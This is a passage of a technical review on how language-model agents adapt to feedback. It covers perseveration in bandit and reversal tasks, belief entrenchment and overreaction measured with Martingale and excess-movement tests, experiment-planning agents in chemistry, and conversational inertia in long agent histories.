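A month earlier, the same group had studied a simpler game in which the environment did not change. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose between planets X and Y in a type of game called a bandit, after the slang name for slot machines. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials, and the researchers repeated the experiment with four combinations of sampling settings.

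In one version, each planet gave a reward 25% of the time, so neither was the better choice. People split their choices almost evenly. In 90% to 97% of runs at temperature 0, the models chose the same planet in at least 80% of trials, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded trials. They almost always began with X, but in many runs they later settled on Y. At another setting, DeepSeek heavily favoured one planet or the other in individual runs but chose X and Y equally often on average, so pooled records would have made it look unbiased.

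These preferences did not reduce the models' expected rewards, because both planets were equally likely to give a reward. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the same habit was nearly ideal. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of trials, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini earned 73 and 74 rewards, compared with an expected 75 for always choosing X. Repetition becomes harmful only when the better option can change, which the later reversal study tested.

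Raising the temperature made the models switch choices more often, but the pattern stayed mostly the same. The clear exception was Gemini at temperature 2.0 in the unequal game, where it switched after half of its failures and earned only 50 rewards. The researchers attribute this to invalid answers, but these made up about 2% of the total, too few to explain the 24 missing rewards.

### A model of learning, with and without repetition

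To explain such behaviour, researchers often fit a small mathematical model to the choices. It assumes that the agent keeps a value $Q$ for each option and revises the value of the chosen one after each outcome:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. The learning rate $\eta$ is the share of the surprise that goes into the new value, and it can differ between gains ($\eta^+$) and losses ($\eta^-$). The values then determine the chance of repeating the last choice:

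$$P(\text{repeat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta D}}$$

$D$ is the value of the last-chosen option minus the value of the other. The inverse temperature, $\beta$, sets how consistently the agent picks the option with the higher value. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ it picks the higher-valued option even when the difference is tiny. $\beta$ describes the observed choices and is separate from the sampling temperature, which was 1.0 for all three models in the reversal study.

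| Agent, fixed schedule | Learning rate for gains | Learning rate for losses | Inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.421 | 0.026 | 3.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.250 | 0.260 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.202 | 0.117 | 5.9 |
| People | 0.935 | 0.755 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.2 has a much lower learning rate and a much higher inverse temperature than people. These differences nearly cancel out after a first win, when the reinforcement learning model gives GPT-5.2 a 77% chance of repeating its choice and people a 78% chance. After five wins and then a loss, with the other option's value still at zero, the chance is 94% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for people.

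This version of the model has no place for plain habit. An agent might repeat its last choice whatever the outcome, and a choice-repetition term, $c$, allows for that:

$$P(\text{repeat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta D + c)}}$$

With $c = 3$, an agent that values both options equally repeats its choice 95% of the time, even if it has learned nothing. In this equation, $c$ is the closest counterpart to policy inertia.

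If a researcher leaves out $c$ and fits the model to such an agent, the other parameters have to account for the repetition. The value difference must stay positive even after a loss, so the fitted learning rate for losses falls towards zero. The small difference that remains must almost determine the choice, so the inverse temperature rises. The fit for DeepSeek under the random schedule looks much like this, with learning rates of 0.143 for gains and 0.030 for losses and an inverse temperature of 7.5. DeepSeek repeated its choice after about 96% of losses, roughly as often as after gains, as an agent that ignored outcomes would.

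Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a high inverse temperature may reflect "unmodelled action repetition biases", and that claims about it are really claims about the model that produced it. But they did not fit a version of the model with a repetition term.

Their earlier bandit study, which capped the inverse temperature at 5, shows the problem even more clearly. Nearly all the estimates ended up just below the cap. If a reward counts as 1, an option that is rewarded a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, and an inverse temperature of 5 then gives at most about a 78% chance of repeating it. The AI models actually repeated their choices after more than 90% of failures, so the fitted model couldn't reproduce their behaviour. The researchers first describe the estimates as genuine determinism, but later recommend adding a perseveration term to test this.

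Models fitted to people's choices can also mistake a habit of repeating choices for a tendency to learn more from gains. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated learners who had this habit but learned equally from gains and losses. Fitting a model without a repetition term wrongly indicated that they learned more from gains. Conversely, fitting a model with a repetition term but only one learning rate indicated a habit in simulated learners who had none. Fitting a model with a repetition term and separate learning rates gave the correct result in both cases. In an experiment on 143 people who saw only the outcome of the option they chose, an apparent bias towards gains disappeared once the model allowed several earlier choices to influence the next one.

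A well-fitted repetition term doesn't prove that past choices influence later ones. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted such a term to three standard bandit algorithms that contain no repetition rule, and all three appeared to perseverate. The algorithms chose whichever option currently looked best, and that option seldom changes from one trial to the next.

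*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that a model that only repeats past choices could predict behaviour in a reversal task reasonably well. Most choices in such a task are repeats, so a model can predict most of them correctly without explaining why anyone switches.

For similar reasons, fitted learning rates are not fixed traits of an agent. Wang and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which each outcome changes the value of the unchosen planet in the opposite direction. With this version fitted to the same choices, DeepSeek's inverse temperature under the random schedule fell from 7.5 to 2.5, and its learning rate for gains rose from 0.14 to 0.52. Estimates for people are also unstable. Schaaf and colleagues tested 47 people twice, five weeks apart, and the correlation between the two estimates of their learning rate for gains was at most 0.12 under every fitting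 method. The raw win-stay and lose-shift rates were more stable, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.55.

Wang and colleagues draw another explanation of rigidity from the version that updates the unchosen planet. They argue that a win makes the rejected planet less attractive without any direct evidence against it, so the agent has more to unlearn when conditions change. But a loss on the chosen planet also makes the rejected one more attractive. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* concludes the opposite about people, that such updating helps them adjust rapidly to a reversal. The updating should slow an agent down only if gains drive it much more strongly than losses do.

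### Thinking before choosing

Wang and colleagues required a one-letter answer and did not compare models with and without extended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in two bandit games that people had also played. One had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted 10 rounds. The other had four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds.

The researchers either asked ordinary models to think out loud or changed the amount of internal reasoning in models built for it, such as o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Thinking made choices less random and increased directed exploration, or trying an option because its payoff is uncertain. In the short game, some thinking models explored much as people did. In the drifting game, thinking substantially narrowed the gap between what the models earned and what the best choices would have earned. The models still did almost no directed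 exploration in that game, and people performed best.

The results for the repetition term fit badly with the idea that language models are generally more rigid than people. In the drifting game, where payoffs averaged around 50 points, people chose as if the option they had just taken were worth about 5 points more. Non-thinking models repeated choices less than people in the short game, and people were again more likely to repeat a choice in the drifting game. The models settled on favourites too early in the drifting game, reaching a peak around round 50 and adjusting only after more evidence of change. But an agent can do that because it trusts old payoffs too much, even if it has no tendency to repeat its last choice.

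### Tools that stop working

Agents face a practical version of the same problem when a tool they have used successfully begins to fail. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the software switched the working group without warning. The switches came at set turns, so their timing did not depend on the agents' success. Ye paired each switch with a control run in which the same group kept working.

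The table compares two versions of the period after turn 40. In one, the group that worked stayed the same, and in the other, a group that had never worked before became the only reliable one.

| Model | Share of calls to the working group, no change | Share of calls to the working group, after the change | Turns completed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 40% | 66% |
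| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 39% |

Even when nothing changed, only about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to the working group, because it habitually called several groups in the same turn. Without this control, it would look as rigid as Gemini. The extra calls were wasteful, but GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of turns after the change. Gemini more often left out the working group altogether. DeepSeek tended either to find the working group and stay with it or to miss it for the whole run, so its average obscures the difference between runs. As Ye points out, an agent that never settled on the old group can't be perseverating when it fails to find the new one. The same caution applies to the earlier DeepSeek model in the reversal study, because it was slow to learn which planet was better in the first place.

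Ye then added a win-stay, lose-shift rule to the prompt, telling the models to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored how well each model kept to the working group through successive changes, with a maximum of 1. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. These two models could evidently follow the rule but had not adopted it on their own. The other two models' scores barely changed.

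The wrong tools always failed, so noisy feedback can't explain these results. Models adapted better in some other tasks with clear feedback. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without notice, and all of them except DeepSeek beat people. In a task from *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct response to every nonsense word reversed at once, and open-weight models, like people, adjusted to the change. In an older test, *Reflection-Bench* (2024), every model missed a regular two-step reversal pattern and repeated the same mistakes across 20 blocks. Models can revise a rule in some settings, but success in one task doesn't reliably predict success in another.

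### How strong recency and rigidity can both occur

The agents that followed the last payoff in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment and the agents that ignored repeated losses in the reversal study both usually repeated a choice after a gain. They differed after a bad outcome. In the game where either one option paid 6 or the other paid 9, with the history in conversation form, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed their choice after every zero. GPT-5.2 changed after fewer than a quarter of its losses.

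One difference between the experiments is that Horowitz and Plonsky also told the agents what the other option would have paid. An agent that got a zero therefore learned that the alternative had just won, which is a much better reason to switch than a loss alone. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o mini also switched without that reason. In another of their tasks, option A always paid nothing, while B usually lost a point and occasionally gained 10. In the conversation format, the model often left A after a zero even when it had just learned that B would have lost. Its choices matched win-stay, lose-shift 92% of the time and the recency rule only 56% of the time.

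Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, varied which outcomes a single model, Anthropic's early Claude 1.3, could see. When it saw only the outcomes of its own choices, its fitted learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. When it also saw the other option's outcomes, it still learned more from better-than-expected outcomes for its own choice, but it learned more from worse-than-expected outcomes for the alternative. The extra information improved its choices but did not remove the bias towards the option it had picked. However, the learning models fitted to its choices had no term for a tendency to repeat past choices, and in Sugawara and Katahira's simulations, leaving out that term produced the same pattern from habit alone.

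Differences between the prompts could also matter. In the reversal study, Wang and colleagues told the models that the better planet could still bring a loss, which is a reason to disregard a single bad result. Horowitz and Plonsky gave no such warning. The warning may have contributed to the low lose-shift rates in the reversal study, but models can evidently be rigid without it, since those in the bandit study with equal options weren't warned either and rarely switched after failures.

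Newer models may respond less to losses than the small models of 2024 did. That would fit the results, but no experiment has tested old and new models on both tasks. No one has varied feedback on the unchosen option for the newer models either, or compared a loss of 100 coins with a reward of zero. Several of these experiments varied sampling temperature, which usually made little difference. Changing the planets' labels and order in the reversal study also made little difference. Thinking and explicit instructions did change behaviour, but in experiments that used other tasks.

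One agent can also show both recency and rigidity. GPT-5.2 changed planets after 21% to 24% of losses but after fewer than 7% of gains, so it responded to the latest outcome. It still kept its previous choice after most losses. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no response to the latest outcome, so its behaviour is closer to repetition alone.

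## Telling overreaction to data from attachment to a prior belief

An agent that keeps choosing the same chemical for its experiments may have favoured it from the start, regardless of the results, or it may be overreacting to the chemical's latest good result. Both can lead to the same choices, so researchers also estimate the agent's beliefs and track how they change. Entrenchment means the beliefs change less than the data justify, and overreaction means they change more. Studies of language models have found both.

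### Why a rational learner can't predict its next change of mind

Suppose a shop's agent thinks there is a 75% chance that supplier A is more reliable than supplier B, and a new report is due tomorrow. If the agent expected the report to raise its belief to 80% on average, it would already have grounds for believing 80%. A rational learner may expect its belief to change, but not in a particular direction on average. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale:

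$$E[b_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at } t] = b_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief at step $t$. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test by regressing changes in belief on the beliefs held beforehand:

$$b_{t+1} - b_t = \beta_0 + M\,b_t + \text{error}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale score, which is zero for a rational learner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which suggests entrenchment. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as happens when an agent overreacts to each new piece of data.

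The other test, from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compares how far beliefs move with how much the agent learns. Movement is the squared change in belief, and uncertainty is $b(1-b)$, which is largest at 50%. Because a rational learner's expected next belief is $b_t$,

$$E[(b_{t+1}-b_t)^2] = E[b_{t+1}^2] - b_t^2 = b_t(1-b_t) - E[b_{t+1}(1-b_{t+1})]$$

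For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction. It is positive when an agent keeps changing its mind without becoming correspondingly surer, and negative when it becomes sure after little movement.

In the supplier example, suppose each report favours the better supplier three times in four, and A is better in 75% of such cases. A report then favours A 62.5% of the time. The table compares a rational agent with two others. The Martingale score calculation assumes that the agent starts at 25% in half of the cases and behaves symmetrically there.

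| Agent | Belief after a report for A | Belief after a report for B | Average belief afterwards | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement | Martingale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 90% | 50% | 75% | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0 |
| Overreacting | 95% | 35% | 72.5% | 0.0850 | 0.0725 | +0.0125 | −0.10 |
| Entrenched | 90% | 70% | 82.5% | 0.0150 | 0.0525 | −0.0375 | +0.30 |

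The excess-movement test and the Martingale score overlap a good deal. Augenblick and Rabin show that excess movement over one step simplifies to $(2b_t - 1)(b_t - b_{t+1})$, which is positive whenever a belief moves back towards 50%. The Martingale score also detects these moves, so when both tests indicate overreaction, the second adds little independent evidence.

Both tests are useful for open-ended tasks because the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer or the strength of the evidence. People don't pass them reliably either. Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 forecasters' beliefs about geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction.

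### How a rational agent can fail the tests

An agent can weigh every report correctly and still appear to overreact if it starts out overconfident. Suppose the agent is 75% sure of A in cases where A is better only half the time. A report then raises its belief to 90% or lowers it to 50%, equally often, so its belief averages 70% afterward. The Martingale score is −0.20. The excess movement is +0.025, twice that of the overreacting agent in the table.

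Base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to prior beliefs, also produces excess movement, so the sign of the excess movement alone doesn't distinguish it from overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin separate the two by comparing the agent with a rational learner who sees the same signals. The agent ends up less certain than the rational learner under base-rate neglect and more certain under overreaction.

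Errors in measuring beliefs can also make a rational agent seem to overreact. Suppose the agent receives no new evidence and stays at 75%, but a researcher's readings are randomly 10 points too high or too low. Two consecutive readings differ by 20 points half of the time, so measured movement averages 0.02 a step. Measured uncertainty doesn't fall on average, because the errors affect it equally before and after each step. The agent's apparent excess movement is therefore 0.02, more than that of the agent that really overreacts.

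The same errors bias the Martingale score. A reading that is too high raises the measured starting belief and lowers the measured change that follows. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, a rational agent's score tends towards

$$M = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(b)+\sigma^2}$$

With true beliefs of 25% and 75% and errors of 10 points, that is −0.14.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, corrected both tests. For the Martingale score, they used the reading from one step earlier in place of the current one to predict the change, because its error is separate from the errors in that change:

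$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

To correct excess movement for noise, they estimated the noise from the amount of reversal between consecutive changes and subtracted it. This works because a single mistaken reading creates a false change and then a false reversal. If an agent overreacts and then swings back, this method treats part of the swing as noise, so it probably understates overreaction. Both corrections assume that the errors average zero and are independent from step to step.

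They checked the method on 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly rational agent, with about as much noise as their real measurements had. The correction changed the Martingale score from −0.035 to +0.002 and excess movement from +0.024 to −0.001.

### Five models choosing chemistry experiments

Akke and colleagues had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) plan series of experiments using seven datasets, which covered proteins, chemical reactions, self-assembling peptides, materials for solar cells and metal catalysts. In one task, the model chose a ligand (a molecule that tunes the catalyst), a base, a solvent, a temperature and a concentration from 1,728 possible combinations. Each round, it proposed five combinations, and software looked up their yields in published data and added the results to the next prompt. Each series lasted ten rounds, with three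 to ten proposals per round depending on the dataset.

Three versions of the prompt gave the model different amounts of prior knowledge. The default version named the reaction and the chemicals. Another replaced most names, though not those of amino acids, with labels such as "ligand_1" and kept basic chemical properties. The blind version removed the chemistry and presented the options as, for example, cars, animals and trees. The underlying results were the same in all three.

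A separate model, GPT-5-mini, estimated beliefs by reading each reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and assigning every option a probability of belonging to the best combination. Akke and colleagues dropped the metal catalysts from this analysis because beliefs about mixtures were too hard to extract. That left 1,350 campaigns across six datasets, five models and three prompts, with 15 repetitions of each combination.

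After the noise correction, the measures showed overreaction in every version of the prompt, with positive excess movement and a negative Martingale score at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as in a typical later round. Akke and colleagues conclude that the first results largely replaced the agent's prior belief, though a large first move can be reasonable because the agent had no earlier data.

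The first update is also where an overconfident starting belief would look most like overreaction. Akke and colleagues report clear overconfidence in the extracted beliefs and can't tell whether it came from the models or from GPT-5-mini. Later updates are better evidence of overreaction, because an agent that is too sure after several batches has probably read too much into them.

They also conclude that the results rule out entrenchment. That holds on average, but their data include an apparent exception. In the task with 1,728 combinations, the best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh, while chemists more often use X-Phos for reactions of this kind. With the chemical names in the prompt, GPT-5.4 used X-Phos in 63.3% of its proposals and CgMe-PPh in 5.6%. In the blind version, the shares were 12.3% and 48.5%. The data were the same in both versions, so prior knowledge must have caused the difference.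 It may have acted mainly at the beginning, by filling the history with X-Phos results that the model then stayed close to.

Prior knowledge helped a little on average, by about one batch of experiments (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.6). The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets when they had the chemical names, but no configuration beat it on average.

### Staying close to the history

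Although their beliefs moved too much, the models kept proposing combinations similar to ones they had already tried. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. They counted how many components of each proposal differed from the nearest combination in the history. The reasoning models stayed closer to the history than every statistical method except one that changes a single component of the best combination so far. Turning reasoning off made the models slightly less sticky.

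The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, and 94% of their exploratory hypotheses mentioned at least one option that appeared in the next batch. But how strongly they favoured exploration in a trace was unrelated to how novel their proposals were.

One explanation is that the models explored one ingredient at a time. A model that intends to explore might put an untested solvent into an otherwise familiar recipe, and the new recipe would still be close to those already tried. This would also explain how overreaction and repetition can occur together, since an agent that reads too much into one good result has a reason to keep proposing similar recipes.

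Telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty barely helped. They avoided uncertain candidates slightly less, but none of the three measures of exploration changed significantly. Akke and colleagues tried only one such instruction, so another might work better.

The researchers then removed the table of past results from the prompt. In this test, the data could still influence the model's choices through a statistical tool that learned from the results and recommended candidates. This no-history agent chose uncertain candidates about as often as Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by acting on random draws from its predictions. Its stated intention to explore also matched its proposals more closely.

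The improvement was smaller by another measure, the share of a proposal's components that differ from the history. In a detailed comparison on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this share was about 30 percentage points lower for the ordinary agent than for random proposals, and about 25 points lower for the agent without the history. It was about 15 points lower for a statistical method that seeks out uncertain candidates, so removing the history closed only about a third of the gap between the ordinary agent and that method.

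The no-history agent also lost its ability to filter the tool's recommendations, because it had kept applying the same filters. Akke and colleagues tested the two changes separately and found that removing the history accounted for most of the effect. This is good causal evidence that showing the agent the history keeps its proposals close to that history. But some of the exploration came from the tool, so the result doesn't show that the model could explore well by itself. It also doesn't show that the history causes overreaction, because the belief analysis didn't include these agents.

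More exploration didn't reliably produce better results. On a scale where random selection scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, removing the history changed the score by −0.06 to +0.02 with chemical names and by −0.02 to +0.05 without them. The effect varied between datasets. Staying close to a good result may be the right strategy for some chemical problems, and removing the history also removes data the model could combine with its chemical knowledge.

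### Models that reason themselves further into a view

He et al. found entrenchment when they tracked how a model's beliefs changed within a single answer. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o read the steps and assigned a probability after each one.

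The Martingale score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 10 points above another, the gap grows by about a point at the next step, and it can keep growing over a long chain of reasoning.

The three exceptions all involved paper reviews under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. He and colleagues had expected that prompt to increase entrenchment, and on average it did. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none was clearly different from zero.

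Random measurement error can't explain the positive scores, because it lowers the Martingale score. He and colleagues didn't correct for it, so the real entrenchment may have been stronger than they measured. However, an underconfident starting belief could produce a positive score. If a model starts at 60% when it should be at 80%, sound reasoning will tend to raise the belief. The forecasts provide some evidence against this explanation, because final probabilities tended to be less accurate when updates were more predictable. He and colleagues didn't find that relationship for paper reviews.

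The evidence from poker is harder to classify. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain, workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference) compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's hidden cards with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only answer, as if it had largely ignored how the opponent played, but the difference was only 0.014 on a measure whose maximum is about 1.

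Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", but the model's updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the evidence (correlation of about 0.06). A belief that jumps at random can end up no nearer to the right answer than one that never moves. The tests for excess movement would probably classify these jumps as overreaction. The model also gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the right figure was 66%, so it had a poor understanding of the cards alone. The model's behavior is better described as a failure to use the evidence than as attachment to a sound prior.

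### Prior knowledge and the strength of evidence

Akke and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found entrenchment where models had rich prior knowledge and no new data, and overreaction where they had no useful prior knowledge and only weak data. Their experiment combined rich knowledge with a few noisy results, and the models overreacted. They also overreacted in the blind version, where their chemical knowledge was useless. Once new data arrive, therefore, how much a model already knows doesn't seem to determine whether it overreacts or stays entrenched.

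The strength of the evidence is a more promising explanation, at least for people. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths. Participants overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. According to the curve fitted to their answers, a signal that should move a belief from 50% to 55% moved it to about 56%, while one that should move it to 90% moved it to about 83%. A few chemistry results out of thousands of possible combinations are often weak evidence about which combination is best, so the same pattern would predict overreaction to them.

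Language models don't always follow this pattern. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), three open models inferred an opponent's type from a series of moves. Llama 3.1 70B's belief updates started at about the right size but became too small in later rounds, although late moves were just as informative as early ones. The length of the history may therefore matter, as well as the strength of each item in it.

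How much a model updates can also depend on whether the evidence is good or bad news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models adjusted a patient's estimated risk more when the evidence was stronger, as they should. But they adjusted it more for bad news than for equally strong good news. The difference was 5 percentage points for subtle evidence and 20 for strong evidence. A single scale from entrenchment to overreaction can't describe an agent that reacts more strongly in one direction.

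The conflicting results may also reflect differences in what the researchers measured. Akke and colleagues compared beliefs before and after new results, while He and colleagues followed beliefs as a model reasoned without new outside evidence. One agent could show both patterns. It might form a strong first impression from the latest batch of results, become more convinced of it while reasoning, and then abandon it when the next batch arrives. Reasoning would then make the overreaction worse. No study has yet measured both stages in the same agent.

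Differences between the models may have contributed too. Most of the models that He and colleagues tested had no extensive training in reasoning, and DeepSeek R1, which did, was clearly the least entrenched. Akke and colleagues measured beliefs only in newer models with reasoning turned on. Their agents also chose which evidence to collect, and *BayesBench* (2026) found that active engagement can bias how models accumulate evidence.

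### Whether the measured beliefs drive the choices

A belief that GPT-5-mini extracts from another model's reasoning may not be the belief behind that model's choice. The written reasoning could leave out something important, or GPT-5-mini could add its own opinion. He et al. asked GPT-4o for its assessment as "an independent third-party observer", so their score may partly measure how persuasive GPT-4o found the argument. Both research groups found that different readers agreed, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the readers could all find the same text persuasive.

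Akke and colleagues addressed the objection by estimating beliefs from the proposals alone. If a ligand appeared in four of five proposals, they inferred a strong belief in it. These action-based beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with those from the reasoning, and they showed the same overreaction. The correlation is partly due to overlap between the two sources, because the reasoning traces often included the final selections. But GPT-5-mini wasn't simply copying those selections, since in 35% of batches the proposals omitted an option to which it had given the highest probability.

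*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between beliefs and choices more directly. Models were given medical cases and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another. If the stated probability contained everything the model used, also knowing the decision should not help predict whether the patient had the disease. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by a fairly small amount for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, about 5% to 6% on average, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

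Looking inside the model doesn't settle the matter either, because a belief can be present there and have little influence on the model's action. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple statistical predictors to recover information about the opponent from each model's internal numbers. The recovered beliefs were usually more accurate than the model's stated ones, but the models made poor use of them. In repeated two-player games, choosing the best response to the recovered belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of cases. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to suggest a different opponent, play moved in the expected direction only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

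These results make the action-based analysis the most relevant part of Akke and colleagues' answer, since it doesn't depend on the reasoning being faithful. But an agent may propose something to explore it, rather than because it expects it to work. An agent that tried a new solvent each week to explore the options would appear to change its mind each week. The noise correction removes some of this back-and-forth, but it can't identify the reason for a choice. The study gives fairly strong evidence that new results shift the models' proposals and written reasoning too far, and weaker evidence about any beliefs inside the models.

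## How an agent's own past answers and notes shape the next one

The chemistry agents explored more once researchers removed past results from their prompts, so something in that history had kept them close to what they had already tried. One likely cause is that language models are trained to predict how a text continues, and a pattern that has appeared several times in a text will often appear again. Developers use this in few-shot prompting, where they put a few worked examples in the prompt and the model treats the next case in the same way. An agent's history has the same form, a series of situations each followed by an answer. The model may therefore copy its earlier answers as if they were examples, although nobody has checked that they were good. In the shop, if thirty weekly records all end in an order of 60, the model is likely to end the thirty-first the same way.

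### Attention to earlier answers

In their ICML paper *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this copying conversational inertia, which could be one cause of policy inertia. They looked for it in a model's attention, the weights a model gives to the tokens already in its context before it writes each new one. The weights add up to 1, and the model takes more information from tokens with larger weights. In a maze game, the model gave unusually large weights to tokens in earlier answers that were at about the same position as the token it was writing. On a chart of the weights, this pattern forms the same diagonal lines that copying an earlier answer word by word would produce.

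As the history grew, the share of attention on earlier answers rose, the share on the environment's messages stayed about the same, and the share on the original instructions fell. The rise may reflect copying and not just the larger number of earlier answers, because the environment's messages also became more numerous without gaining share.

These patterns are suggestive at best. A large attention weight means the model drew on a token, but the answer might have been the same without it. Agents also tend to answer in a fixed format, so matching positions in different answers often hold matching parts. Wan and colleagues don't claim that the diagonal attention causes poor results. Changing the history and watching what the agent does is a better test.

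### Full, sliding and periodically cleared histories

They ran that test in eight text environments, including the maze, an online shop, household chores and the word game Hangman. The full history kept every round, each made up of a message from the environment and the model's answer. The sliding window kept only the latest six rounds. In the third version, the history grew to 12 rounds, then the software cut it back to the latest one and it grew again. The table gives average scores out of 100.

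| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Periodically cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The full history was worst for all three models, which are small and answered without extended reasoning. Periodic clearing clearly beat the sliding window for two of them and barely did for Llama. The amount of text can't explain that difference, because both methods give the model about six rounds on average. A sliding window always contains several recent answers, so a loop can continue, while periodic clearing regularly leaves the model with only one answer to copy.

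Qwen3-8B's score fell to 62.2 when the software cleared its history more often, cutting it back to the latest round at every step. GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history than with clearing, both in the household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and in the online shop (45.5 against 39.8). Some household tasks require an agent to remember which places it has already searched.

In a more controlled test in the maze, the researchers always started the agent from the same position but gave it one of two invented histories. In one, it had moved left, left, up and up, the direct route to that position. In the other, it had moved back and forth (right, left, right and left). The goal and the available moves were the same, so the history should hardly have mattered. After the back-and-forth history, the agent reached the goal in 2 of 64 attempts (3.1%) with a sliding window and 21 of 64 (32.8%) with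 periodic clearing. The sliding window dropped the invented moves after a few steps, but by then the agent had presumably filled it with similar moves of its own.

### Training a model to copy itself less

Wan and colleagues also used the difference between long and short histories to create training data, a method they call context preference learning. It doesn't require anyone to know which actions are good. During a task, the model proposes one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the latest six rounds. If the two actions differ and the task has lasted at least 20 steps, the pair becomes a training example, with the short-history action marked as better. The software carries out the full-history action and adds the result to both histories, so the examples come from the poorer path, where the agent is more likely to be stuck.

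The researchers collected 1,000 pairs from each environment and adjusted about 0.4% of the model's weights to minimise

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{short}} \mid C)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{short}} \mid C)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{long}} \mid C)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{long}} \mid C)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the short history, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss $L$ falls as the model in training becomes more likely than the original to choose the short-history action and less likely to choose the full-history action.

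Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing, from 64.9 to 67.4 with the sliding window and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. It improved with the full history even though it saw only short histories during training. But the corresponding changes for Llama3.1-8B were +0.6, +0.1 and −0.4, so the method may not transfer well between models. The training pairs also came from the same eight environments as the tests, so some of Qwen's gain could reflect familiarity with them. However, a version that adjusted only 0.02% of the weights, which leaves little room for memorising particular games, still scored 71.0.

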